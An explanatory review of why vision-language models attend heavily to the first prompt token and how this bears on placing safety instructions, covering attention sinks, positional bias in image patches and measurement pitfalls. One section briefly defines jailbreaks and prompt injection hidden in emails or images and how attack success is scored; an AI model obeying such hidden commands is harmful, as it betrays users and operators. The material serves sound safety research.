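# Why multimodal language models attend to early tokens, and what this means for placing safety instructions

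## How does a multimodal model read a prompt?

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. The most common kind, the vision-language model, answers questions about photographs, screenshots and scanned documents. It turns its input into one sequence of tokens, each of which is a piece of text or a vector that represents part of an image. It then writes its answer by predicting one token at a time. For each prediction, it uses a mechanism called attention to gather information from the tokens already in the sequence. Several measurements show that tokens near the start of the sequence receive a disproportionate share of attention.

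Developers normally put their rules for the model at the very start of the prompt. These include any safety instructions, which tell the model to refuse harmful requests or to ignore untrusted commands. A token can receive a great deal of attention and change the answer very little, because of how the model processes a prompt. The attention that early tokens receive therefore doesn't show that the start is a good place for a safety instruction, or for an attacker's text or image.

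### From a photograph to a sequence of tokens

When a user uploads a photograph of a street to a chat assistant and asks what colour the car is, most open vision-language models process the request with a vision encoder, a small connector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a family of open models that is the simplest well-documented example of this design.

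The encoder cuts the picture into square patches. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-type models on images of 336 by 336 pixels with patches of 14 by 14, which gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder puts these values into a vector, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a code for the patch's location (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). The vectors then pass through the encoder's own attention layers, where attention runs in both directions, so every patch can draw on every other (*Reading Images Like Texts*, 2025). The connector projects each resulting vector to the size that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the 576 vectors as tokens in the same sequence as the text.

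Kim and colleagues found that image tokens entering the language model are poor matches for the words in its vocabulary, with cosine similarities of about 0.1 and nearest neighbours such as "_status". At the model's output, the nearest words often fit the picture ("tail" and "belly" for patches of a cat). So the language model does much of the visual processing itself, partly through attention. When the same researchers trained a model of 3 billion parameters in which image tokens could not gather information by attention, its score on vision-centred benchmarks fell from 39.3 to 24.9. With 7 billion parameters, the score fell less, from 45.0 to 40.8.

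The number of tokens per image varies a lot between models, which changes the distance between the start of the prompt and the question. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL uses patches of the same size but merges only four neighbouring patches into each token, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), so the same image would take 1,024 tokens.

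The image then joins the text. The usual order is a BOS token (a "beginning of sequence" marker), the system prompt (text from the developer or operator), the image, the question and finally the answer. With a system prompt of 40 tokens and a question of 8, both invented for illustration, the street photograph gives this sequence:

| Part | Tokens | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| BOS token | 1 | 1 |
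| System prompt | 40 | 2–41 |
| Image | 576 | 42–617 |
| Question | 8 | 618–625 |
| Answer | one more at each step | from 626 |

The image makes up 92% of the prompt, and a safety instruction in the system prompt sits almost 600 tokens away from the answer it should govern. The table leaves out the short labels that mark whose turn it is.

Some models depart from this order, so "the first token" is not the same thing in every model. Qwen's language models have no BOS token, according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, so position 1 holds a control token that opens the first turn. Since Qwen3, they have also had no default system message, so the user's material begins almost immediately if the operator doesn't write one. The LLaVA-1.5 prompt format in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* also has no system prompt, and the image comes straight after the label for the user's turn, so the early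 tokens are mostly image tokens.

The image can come before or after the question. Liu and colleagues randomised the order of the two in the first turn of LLaVA's training conversations. *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, by contrast, was trained on prompts with the image directly after the user label.

The bias toward early tokens concerns the start of the prompt, at positions near 1. Research on refusals also uses the phrase "early tokens", but for the first words of the *answer*, such as "I cannot", which start at position 626 in the example. A finding about one group of tokens is weak evidence about the other.

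### How attention works

The language model is a transformer, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). It keeps a vector for each token and updates it in every layer. Within a layer, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on. The closer the match, the more of the other token's value goes into the update.

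The attention weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key, and $d_k$ the number of entries in each. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The exponentials and the division by their sum make up the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

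Suppose a prompt has three tokens, BOS, one image token and one word, and that queries and keys have four entries each. The word's query is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for BOS, (1, 1, 0, 0) for the image token and (1, −1, 0, 0) for the word. The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing them by the square root of 4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the word's attention weights, which are 0.67 for BOS, 0.24 for the image token and 0.09 for the word itself.

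Softmax gives every token the model can attend to a weight above zero, because an exponential is always positive. The weights must also add up to 1, so the model has to distribute all of its attention even when little of it is useful. This is one explanation for attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

The condition *j* ≤ *i* in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to the tokens before it. Language models train by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could attend to the token they are supposed to predict. As Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, the first token can therefore never take in information from any other, while every later token can draw on the first.

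Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens receive more total attention even when all scores are equal. In the three-token prompt, equal scores would put all of BOS's attention on itself, split the image token's attention evenly between BOS and itself, and split the word's attention evenly among all three tokens. BOS would then receive 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 of the 3 units of attention, and the word only 0.33. Part of any raw surplus of attention to early tokens comes from this effect, and a fair measurement has to correct for it.

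The mask also applies within the image. Patches typically enter row by row, so a patch at the bottom can attend to one at the top but not the reverse. Kim and colleagues consider this restriction artificial because an image has no order in time, and they remove it in their variant of LLaVA.

Apart from the mask, nothing so far depends on word order, so models need a positional encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines, different for each position, to each token's vector. Rotary encoding (RoPE), the common form today, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Images complicate this because they have two dimensions. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *Qwen-3D* (2026) describes it, each token has three position numbers, for time, height and width. For text all three are equal, which makes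 the encoding the same as ordinary RoPE. The causal mask still follows the order of the sequence.

Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 28 layers with 16 heads each for the language part of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model in the generation after Qwen2.5-VL, so one prompt produces 448 tables of attention weights. Any claim that "the model attends to early tokens" is based on an average over some of these tables or a selection from them, and two papers that average differently can report different results for the same model.

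What a layer computes does not replace a token's vector. The layer adds its results to the vector already there, and this is the residual connection. In the notation of Shayegani and colleagues,

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)},$$

where *h* is the token's vector after layer *l*, *a* is what attention contributes, and *m* comes from a small network that works on each token separately. Some of a token's original content can therefore survive through many layers of additions.

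Newer models depart from this standard design. Qwen3-VL feeds features from three levels of its vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so image information enters at more than one layer, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3.5 departs further by using linear attention in most layers, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of computing a softmax weight for each one. Qwen's model card for the 9-billion-parameter version lists 24 linear-attention layers out of 32, and the other eight follow the formula above. In the 2-billion-parameter version, *ReLoop-UME* counts six softmax layers out of 24, with eight heads each, which gives 48 tables of attention weights, compared with 448 in Qwen3-VL-2B. Results about attention weights in older models may not apply to newer ones.

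### Attention, influence and the answer

A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little to the result. In the three-token example, if each value is a single number, BOS might have a value of 0.1 and the image token and the word a value of 1 each. Multiplying each value by its attention weight gives 0.07 for BOS, 0.24 for the image token and 0.09 for the word, for a total of 0.40. BOS received two thirds of the attention but supplied about a sixth of the result. Lee cites work that found a similar pattern in real models, where early tokens attract high attention scores while their values stay small.

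This describes only one head in one layer, but influence builds up across layers and can travel indirectly. If the word takes in part of the image token in the first layer, then a later token that attends to the word in the second layer also receives some of the image, even if it doesn't attend to the image itself. The natural way to measure this influence is by how much a token's final vector would change if an input token changed slightly. This is the derivative $\partial h_i^{(L)} / \partial x_s$, where $x_s$ is the input token and $h_i^{(L)}$ is the vector of token *i* after the last layer. The full table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. Lee takes the idea from the theory of graph neural networks (networks that pass information between connected points). Researchers in that field consider it the most faithful measure of how well a signal gets through, but they rarely use its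 theoretical bounds directly because the computation becomes impractical at scale.

The model predicts the first word of its answer from the final vector of the prompt's last token, so an earlier token affects that word only by influencing the last token. Information from an instruction at position 2 must reach the last token, at position 625, either directly or through the tokens in between.

A token can change the final vector without changing any word of the answer, if the most likely word was already much more probable than the alternatives. To learn whether a safety instruction works better at the start or the end, researchers have to run the prompts with the instruction in each position and count how often the model follows it. An attention map may help explain the result, but it cannot replace this test.

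Security evaluations usually count successful attacks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its safety training should make it refuse. A prompt injection is a command that someone hides in material the model was only supposed to read, such as an email or an image. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that produce the unwanted output, and it depends on how the answers are scored. Shayegani and colleagues score them in two ways. The first counts an attack as successful when the answer contains none of a list of stock refusals, such as "I cannot assist". The second uses another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge the answer. Under the first method, a rambling, useless reply counts as a success, so rates from papers that score differently are hard to compare.

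## Do earlier tokens really receive more attention in multimodal models?

The claim that multimodal models attend to early tokens can mean that the first token or the whole system prompt receives a lot of attention, that earlier images receive more than later ones, or that the top of an image receives more than the bottom. Researchers have studied each of these in open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The first token and the system prompt do receive very large shares of attention in some of these models. Within a single image, however, attention is biased toward later patches, and there is too little evidence to tell whether earlier or later images receive more attention when a prompt contains several.

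### The system prompt as a block

The best-known measurement comes from research on token pruning, which speeds up a model by discarding some of the image tokens that make up most of a typical prompt. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B to find which tokens the model could do without, using 1,000 image-text pairs from four benchmarks of captioning, visual question answering and reasoning. For each answer token, the researchers recorded how much attention went to the system prompt, the image, the user's question and the answer so far. They averaged over all heads and compared the first 2 of the model's 32 layers with the other 30.

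In the 30 deeper layers, the system prompt received 85% of the attention. Image tokens made up 64% of the input, but a system-prompt token received 472 times as much attention as an image token on average. At that ratio, if the system prompt had 40 tokens, all 576 image tokens together would receive about 2.6% of the attention. Attention was much more even in the first two layers, where an image token received about half as much as a system-prompt token on captioning tasks.

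Chen and colleagues used this to develop FastV, a method that discards the image tokens with the least attention after an early layer. LLaVA-1.5-13B could lose half of its image tokens after layer 2 with no drop in average performance. To explain the result, they proposed that the shallow layers gather the image's content into a few "anchor" tokens outside the image, which the deeper layers then attend to.

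That can't account for the system prompt's 85% share. LLaVA's system prompt comes before the image, so the causal mask prevents its tokens from attending to the image. The question's tokens come after the image and could serve as anchors in this sense.

In the attention maps that Chen and colleagues drew for one response, a few strong vertical lines run through the system prompt in the deeper layers. These lines mean that the same few tokens receive high attention at every step of the answer, which suggests that the model does not spread the 85% evenly over the developer's instructions.

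### What a block average can hide

A hypothetical prompt has 640 tokens, with 40 in the system prompt (including the first token of the sequence), 576 in the image and 24 in the question. If the last token spread its attention evenly, each token would receive 1/640, or about 0.16%, and the whole system prompt would receive 6.25%.

Now suppose that a researcher measures 50% for the system prompt. That is eight times its uniform share, and it looks as if the model attends closely to the developer's rules. But suppose also that the first token alone takes 45 of those 50 points:

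| Tokens | Number | Uniform share | Assumed share | Assumed ÷ uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.16% | 45% | 288 |
| Rest of the system prompt | 39 | 6.1% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Image and question | 600 | 93.75% | 50% | 0.53 |

The 39 tokens that contain the instruction together receive 5% of the attention, less than an even spread would give them. Anyone who saw only the block average would conclude that they receive more than an even spread would give them.

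The instruction does somewhat better than 0.82 suggests, because the first token takes so much attention that nearly everything else must fall below its uniform share. Without the first token, 55% of the attention remains for 639 tokens. The instruction gets 5 of those 55 percentage points, or 9.1%, whereas an even split would give it 6.1%. In this example, it therefore receives about 1.5 times as much attention per token as the image and question. That is still far less than "eight times uniform" suggests, and real models could fall on either side of 1.5. To show where they fall, a study has to report the first token separately from the text that follows it.

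### The first token on its own

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tracked the first token's share of attention across the layers for five combinations of model and input type, with 500 samples each. They measured it while the model processed the prompt, before it wrote any answer. They then lifted the causal mask for the first token only, in a single layer, so that it could draw on the whole prompt, and measured its share again.

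The first token's share of attention fell in all five settings, by between 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and 52 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. A share can't fall below zero, so the first token in Qwen3-VL must have held at least 52% of the attention before the change, averaged over depth. For Llama, the same reasoning shows only that the first token held at least 2%.

The causal mask alone explains very little of the 52%. If all attention scores in a 640-token prompt were equal, the mask would give the first token an average of only 1.1% of the attention.

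Zhu and colleagues call the first position "BOS" (beginning of sequence) throughout, although Qwen's models have a turn marker there. So the first position can receive a large share of attention without a dedicated beginning-of-sequence token.

The experiment also shows that the attention the first token receives is only loosely related to what it contributes. In the unmodified Qwen models, the first token's vector was nearly the same for every prompt, because the mask prevents it from taking in information from other tokens. With the mask lifted, the vector could be matched to its own prompt among 500 candidates at best 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B (chance would be 0.2%). Benchmark scores also rose, but not in proportion to the shift in attention. Llama's attention shifted by 2 points and it beat the strongest alternative method by 3.60 points on average, while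 Qwen3-VL's attention shifted by 52 points and it beat that method by 1.36.

The models also differed in where the first token's lost attention went. In the Gemma 3 vision-language models, most of it went to the image, while in Qwen3-VL almost all of it went to the question and instruction. So when the first token's share of attention shrinks, the instruction's share grows in some models but hardly at all in others.

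Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) also measured attention in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, averaging over all layers and heads. They studied two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (3 and 7 billion). In one example from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the first token received about 30% of the attention at each step of the answer. They single out that model and Qwen2.5-VL-3B for giving the first token a high share, so the size of the effect seems to vary even within a model family.

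Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the models needed this attention. In their main task, Fruit-Math, they gave the model a photograph of a fruit beside an unrelated arithmetic puzzle and asked it to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. When they stopped later tokens from attending to the first token at every step, LLaVA-OneVision-7B named the fruit correctly in 71.1% of cases, up from 64.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 67.0%, up from 64.8%. Both also answered the puzzle more often. At least on this task, the models did not need to attend to the first token, although it received perhaps the largest single share of attention.

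### Sinks inside the image

Later tokens can also attract attention that has little to do with their content. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found image patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B that received high attention from every word of the text. The same patches stood out whether the word was "knife" or "cup", though they showed neither. Most were in the background of the picture. Kang and colleagues named them visual attention sinks.

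These patches have something in common with the BOS token. In both, a few particular entries of the token's vector take extreme values. For LLaVA-1.5-7B there are two such entries, numbers 1415 and 2533, and the model inherits them from the language model on which its developers built it. Kang and colleagues score a token *x* by the larger of these entries, relative to the typical size of all *D* entries:

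$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \,\in\, \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

A token counts as a sink if its score is 20 or more. Patches with high attention fell into two clearly separate groups by score, so the score can distinguish sinks from patches that are relevant to the word.

When the researchers stopped the text from attending to the sink patches, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches caused a large drop. The sinks also added much less to the vectors of the text tokens than other patches did, despite their high attention weights.

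Kang and colleagues redirected 60% of the attention on sinks to other image tokens, but only in heads that already focused on the image. Scores improved across the benchmarks for six models, mostly by a point or two. When they did the same in *every* head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. So in many heads the attention on sinks serves some purpose, even if the sinks' own content is useless.

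Padding can become a sink too. LLaVA-1.5 pads non-square pictures to make them square. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, found inflated attention on this padding whether they filled it with a single colour or random noise. When they filled it with a mirror image of the photograph, the sinks moved to structured areas of the background.

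The attention totals for the image and the system prompt are therefore unreliable for comparing the two. Part of the image's total goes to empty sky or padding, and part of the system prompt's total goes to its first token.

### Earlier and later patches in one image

Researchers have repeatedly found that LLaVA-1.5 pays more attention to the bottom of a picture than to the top. Since image patches usually enter the sequence from the top row down, this suggests that an early position is not enough to attract more attention.

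In *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 samples and measured how much attention the last text token gave each of the 576 image patches, averaged over heads. Later patches received more attention, starting in the first layer. The bias was strongest in the shallow layers and weakened after about the tenth. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency over 8,910 samples from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in a picture. FastV, which selects patches by attention, kept those near the end of the image far more often than the rest.

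Zhao and colleagues put a number on the slope. They fitted the curve

$$f(x) = \mu\, e^{\sigma x}$$

to the average attention, where *x* runs from 0 at the first patch to 1 at the last. The last patch then receives $e^{\sigma}$ times as much as the first. Across four benchmarks and four pruning methods, which each measure attention a little differently, σ lay between 0.70 and 1.52. The last patch therefore received between 2.0 and 4.6 times as much attention as the first. Pruning exaggerates the difference, because it keeps only the patches at the top of the ranking. For the frequency with which the methods kept a patch, σ lay between 1.42 and 3.06, so on the fitted curve the last patch survived 4 to 21 times as often as the first.

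This extra attention doesn't mean that the bottom of the picture matters more. Zhang and colleagues kept only one quarter of the patches at a time and checked how well the model still answered. In the shallow layers, patches from the centre gave the best results, even though the last quarter had the most attention. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that attention was a better guide to which patches the model needed once they removed the effect of position. They divided each patch's attention by the fitted curve before pruning, and with 128 patches left, FastV's average score over ten benchmarks rose from 59.6 to 61.7.

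The two groups disagree about the cause. Zhang and colleagues blame rotary encoding, which tends to lower the match between tokens as the distance between them grows. The text comes after the image, so the bottom rows are closest to it. The bias disappeared when they gave all patches the same position number, which supports their explanation. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also shows that the numbering matters. When LLaVA-1.5-7B's image was pruned to 64 tokens, the text attended more to those tokens if they had consecutive position numbers than if they kept their original numbers, with gaps.

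Zhao and colleagues think that the bias comes from how language models learn, and that changing the encoding can't fully remove it. When they left rotary encoding out of the attention scores that FastV uses to rank image patches, FastV's average score fell from 59.6 to 58.4. But this experiment tests whether the ranking picks useful patches, not whether the position bias survived, so it is weak evidence against Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

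LLaVA-1.5 attends strongly to a few tokens in the system prompt and has a weaker preference for image tokens close to the text. A safety instruction that comes after the first token and before an image with many tokens may benefit from neither tendency. Newer models could behave differently. For example, Qwen2.5-VL gives each image patch separate position numbers for height and width, so a patch's distance from the text depends on more than its place in the sequence.

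### Earlier and later images

*Logit-Attention Divergence* (Xian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether earlier images in a prompt, each taken as a whole, draw more attention than later ones. In its task, a model sees several candidate images and a caption, and must give the number of the image that matches. LLaVA-OneVision often chose certain positions regardless of the caption.

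Attention to each image was measured by summing the attention weights from the last token of the query, in five examples where the matching image was always the fourth. Attention correctly peaked at the fourth image, but the model's output scores peaked at the third, which was a wrong answer.

This is good evidence that attention and answers don't always match, although five examples are very few. It doesn't show whether attention favours early or late images, because the matching image stayed in the same place each time. In a later step of their method, Xian and colleagues rotate the order of the images until the match has occupied every position, then average the attention each position received. This evens out the effect of content, so what remains is due to position.

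They divide by this average before using attention to correct the model's choice, because they expect position to affect raw attention. The effects they name include the attention sink and the tendency of language models to neglect the middle of a long input. If the second effect governs attention to images or passages of text, the ends would receive more attention than the middle, and "earlier receives more" would be the wrong description.

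### How attention to the instruction changes during the answer

Most of these figures are averages or snapshots, but a model's attention shifts as it writes its answer. To track these shifts, Gupta and colleagues added up the attention from each answer token to the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the answer so far. They then subtracted each part's average over all steps and samples. The result shows only changes, so a part that receives a constant 30% of the attention, as the first token nearly does in some models, scores close to zero.

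In Fruit-Math, attention to the image peaked when the model named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it gave the number. Asking for the two answers in reverse order swapped the peaks. Attention to the instruction rose at the start of the answer and again when the model moved from the fruit to the puzzle. The peaks were sharpest in the late layers, while attention in the early layers shifted in the same direction but less. A task with two questions about one chart produced a similar pattern, as did a text-only task for Qwen2-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

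The brief peak in attention to the instruction at the handoff was essential for answering the puzzle. When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the instruction at that moment only, LLaVA-OneVision-7B went from answering the puzzle in 83.9% of cases to 0.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 84.2% to 1.2%. These percentages count any valid answer, right or wrong (the models solved only about 4% of the puzzles correctly even without the block). Their accuracy on the fruit, which they had already named, did not suffer. By contrast, blocking attention to the first token throughout did no harm, even though that token received a large, steady share of attention.

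The timing of added attention also mattered. In another task, LLaVA-OneVision-7B had to describe a spatial relation in an image and the conflicting relation in its caption. It got both right in 21.3% of cases. This rose to 49.8% when the researchers amplified its attention to the image as it began to describe the image's relation, and to the text as it began to describe the caption's. When they amplified its attention to the image throughout the answer, it got both right in 8.6% of cases.

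The instruction in these experiments was the user's task, not a safety instruction, and it came late in LLaVA-OneVision's prompt, after the image and the puzzle and close to the answer. If models treat a rule in the system prompt in a similar way, they may need to attend to it only at a few points, such as when they begin to answer or turn to a new request. We could learn very little about this from an average over the whole answer, like the 85% that Chen and colleagues measured.

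## Why does the first token attract so much attention?

The first token attracts so much attention mainly because softmax forces an attention head's weights to add up to 1, even when no token in the prompt is relevant to that head. The model can put the surplus on the first token, where it does little harm. The experiments behind this explanation used text-only models with one million to 405 billion parameters. Vision-language models contain language models of the same kind, and some also give the first token a very large share of attention, so the explanation probably applies to them too, though these experiments did not test that.

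### Heads with nothing to fetch

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a text-only model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector of any token and BOS has the smallest, so the head changes a token's vector a lot after an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere.

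The first token can take most of the attention and add little, because a token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value. For example, a first token with a weight of 0.7 and a value of size 0.1 contributes 0.07, while an image token with a weight of 0.3 and a value of size 2 contributes 0.6.

The same arithmetic shows why such a token is useful to a model. If the head has no relevant information to retrieve, it can put 0.98 of its weight on the first token and 0.02 on the image token. Its output then has a size of at most 0.098 + 0.04, or about 0.14, so the residual connection carries the current token's vector forward almost unchanged. Without the first token, all the weight would fall on the image token, and the head would add an unneeded vector of size 2.

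The causal mask makes the first token well suited to this, because every later token can attend to it and none can change its vector. If every prompt starts with the same BOS token, that token always has the same key and value in a given head, and training can make the key easy to match and the value close to zero.

### A short key that matches almost every query

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured these vectors in Llama-3-8B. From the early layers on, the first token's vector was far longer than those of other tokens because a few of its entries were extreme. These entries are called massive activations, and they also occur in LLaVA's visual sinks. The first token's keys and values, however, were much shorter than average.

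The model rescales each vector to a standard size before it computes queries, keys and values. In a vector with a few enormous entries, the rescaling keeps those entries large and shrinks the rest to nearly zero. The rescaled vector points in an unusual direction, and so does the key the model computes from it.

A short key would normally get a low score. But the score is a dot product, which depends on the angle between the two vectors as well as their lengths:

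$$q \cdot k = \|q\| \, \|k\| \cos(q, k)$$

In an example with invented numbers, a query of length 10 gives a score of 16 to a first-token key of length 2 at a cosine of 0.8, but only 8 to an ordinary key of length 8 at a cosine of 0.1. Gu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3-8B, where the angle between the first key and other tokens' queries was small enough to outweigh the key's short length. They compare the first key to a bias, a constant that raises the score of one position regardless of the query.

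Researchers trained small models of about 60 million parameters and, in a modified version, gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value of zero. They counted a head as having a sink if one position received more than 30% of its attention on average. In the ordinary model, the first token was a sink in 18% of heads. In the modified model, the extra key was a sink in 73% of heads and the first token in none. The two models predicted text equally well, with a loss of 3.73 for the ordinary model and 3.72 for the modified one (lower is better). So a key that contributes nothing to a head's output can replace the first token as the sink. When the researchers gave the extra key a large value instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token.

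Sinks were absent at the start of training and appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. Chat training barely affects them. In Llama-3-8B, the first token was a sink in 99% of heads both before and after chat training. Models learn to follow instructions during chat training, so the attention on the first token is not a sign that the model has learned to follow instructions placed at the start.

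The token's meaning also matters little. When Gu and colleagues fed Llama-3-8B random tokens, the first one was still a sink in 91% of heads. When they repeated one token throughout the sequence, the sink disappeared because every position had the same vector with the same massive activations.

Training can also move the sink. When the researchers always put the same token at the second or third position during training, a sink formed there. In another run, they gave the model the first five tokens as a prefix it never had to predict, and the sink formed on one of those five, though not always the first. An ordinary model never has to predict its first token either, which may partly explain why that token can serve as a sink.

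### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to particular weights in a text-only model of 124 million parameters. In GPT-2, each head adds a fixed vector $b_Q$, the query bias, to every query. As a result, the score of each position *j* includes the term

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_k x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the token's vector and $W_k$ the matrix that turns it into a key. This term doesn't depend on which token is attending. For position 1 it is very large. The first layer's small per-token network turns the code for position 1 into massive activations, and the bias and key matrix together give extra weight to exactly those entries.

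The researchers then disabled parts of this circuit while the model processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each, and measured how much attention later tokens gave to position 1:

| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's content, keep its position code | 56.1% |
| Replace the code for position 1 with the code for position 2 | 1.7% |
| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
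| Zero the three parts of the key matrix that read the massive activations | 36.7% |
| Zero three random parts of the key matrix | 56.3% |

GPT-2's attention sink depends almost entirely on the positional encoding and not at all on what the first token is. This isn't true of all models. Gu and colleagues found sinks of normal strength in models with no positional encoding, and many models have sinks without a query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form differently in different architectures, so a fix that works on GPT-2's circuit may fail in another model.

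### Does the sink prevent over-mixing?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks have a more specific benefit, which is to slow down what they call over-mixing. Every attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors with one another, and after too much mixing the tokens become hard to tell apart. Lee compares this to stirring dollops of paint, which form swirls at first but eventually turn into a single colour. A head that attends to a sink mixes in almost nothing, because the sink's value is near zero.

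Their mathematical argument uses the derivative that measures how strongly an input token $x_i$ affects another token's final vector. They show that it cannot exceed a certain sum over paths:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)} \, \bar a^{(L-1)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}$$

A path goes from token *i* to token *j* in *L* steps, one per layer. Each $\bar a$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads, with a small extra term when the path stays at the same token. *C* is a constant that depends on the model.

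If a path has three steps and a single head, and each step has a weight of 0.2, the product of the weights is 0.008. If a sink then takes 80% of the attention in each layer and the other weights shrink in proportion, each step has a weight of 0.04 and the product is 0.000064, which is 125 times smaller. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and it ignores how a changed token would alter the attention weights themselves. It shows that a sink can limit the spread of information, but not how much it does so in practice.

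Barbero and colleagues first tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word of a text, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread. Changing the word altered the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the BOS token.

They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts cut to different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many. This is good evidence for the over-mixing explanation. The need to dispose of surplus attention can't by itself explain the difference, because attention weights have to add up to 1 in short texts too.

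The evidence on model size is weaker. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave the BOS token more than 80% of their attention in three sizes of Llama 3.1. It was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model (32 layers), 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model (80 layers), and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model (126 layers). That fits the idea that deeper models need more protection from mixing, but these models also differ in width and number of heads. Gu and colleagues found stronger sinks in larger models in only one of the five model families they compared. They used a 30% threshold, at which even Llama-3-8B is close to the maximum, so their measure could easily miss a trend.

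In a final set of training runs, Barbero and colleagues varied how they packed documents together. When every training sequence began with a BOS token, 91% of heads had a sink there. Deleting the token at test time reduced that share to 0.05% and made the model's predictions much worse, raising the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. When BOS was absent from training, 65% of heads had a sink at whichever token came first, and the loss was a normal 2.70.

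A sink forms with or without a BOS token, but a model trained with one always present depends on it. This makes the Gemma test harder to interpret. If Gemma depends on its BOS token in the same way, removing the token damages the whole computation, and the effect of changing a word may spread further partly because of that damage.

### When a softmax model must have a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need a sink to perform one type of task. In this task, each sequence starts with BOS and contains one token marked as a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding BOS. At every other position, it must output zero. Some real heads do similar things, such as Gemma's apostrophe head and a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first position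 on Wikipedia text.

At a position without the trigger, the attention weights still add up to 1. If much of the weight falls on ordinary tokens, the output can be zero only if their values are close to zero. But the model uses the same values to compute the average at the trigger, so it can't shrink them. The weight therefore has to go to BOS, which has no content to average.

The theorem applies under these conditions:

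- The model consists of softmax attention layers only.
- The contents of the tokens are independent random draws from a continuous distribution with bounded density.
- The model's worst error over all possible inputs is close to zero.

In a one-layer model, BOS must then receive nearly all the attention at every position except the trigger. The result is much weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at least one position. It can't explain why 78% of the heads in a large Llama model have a sink.

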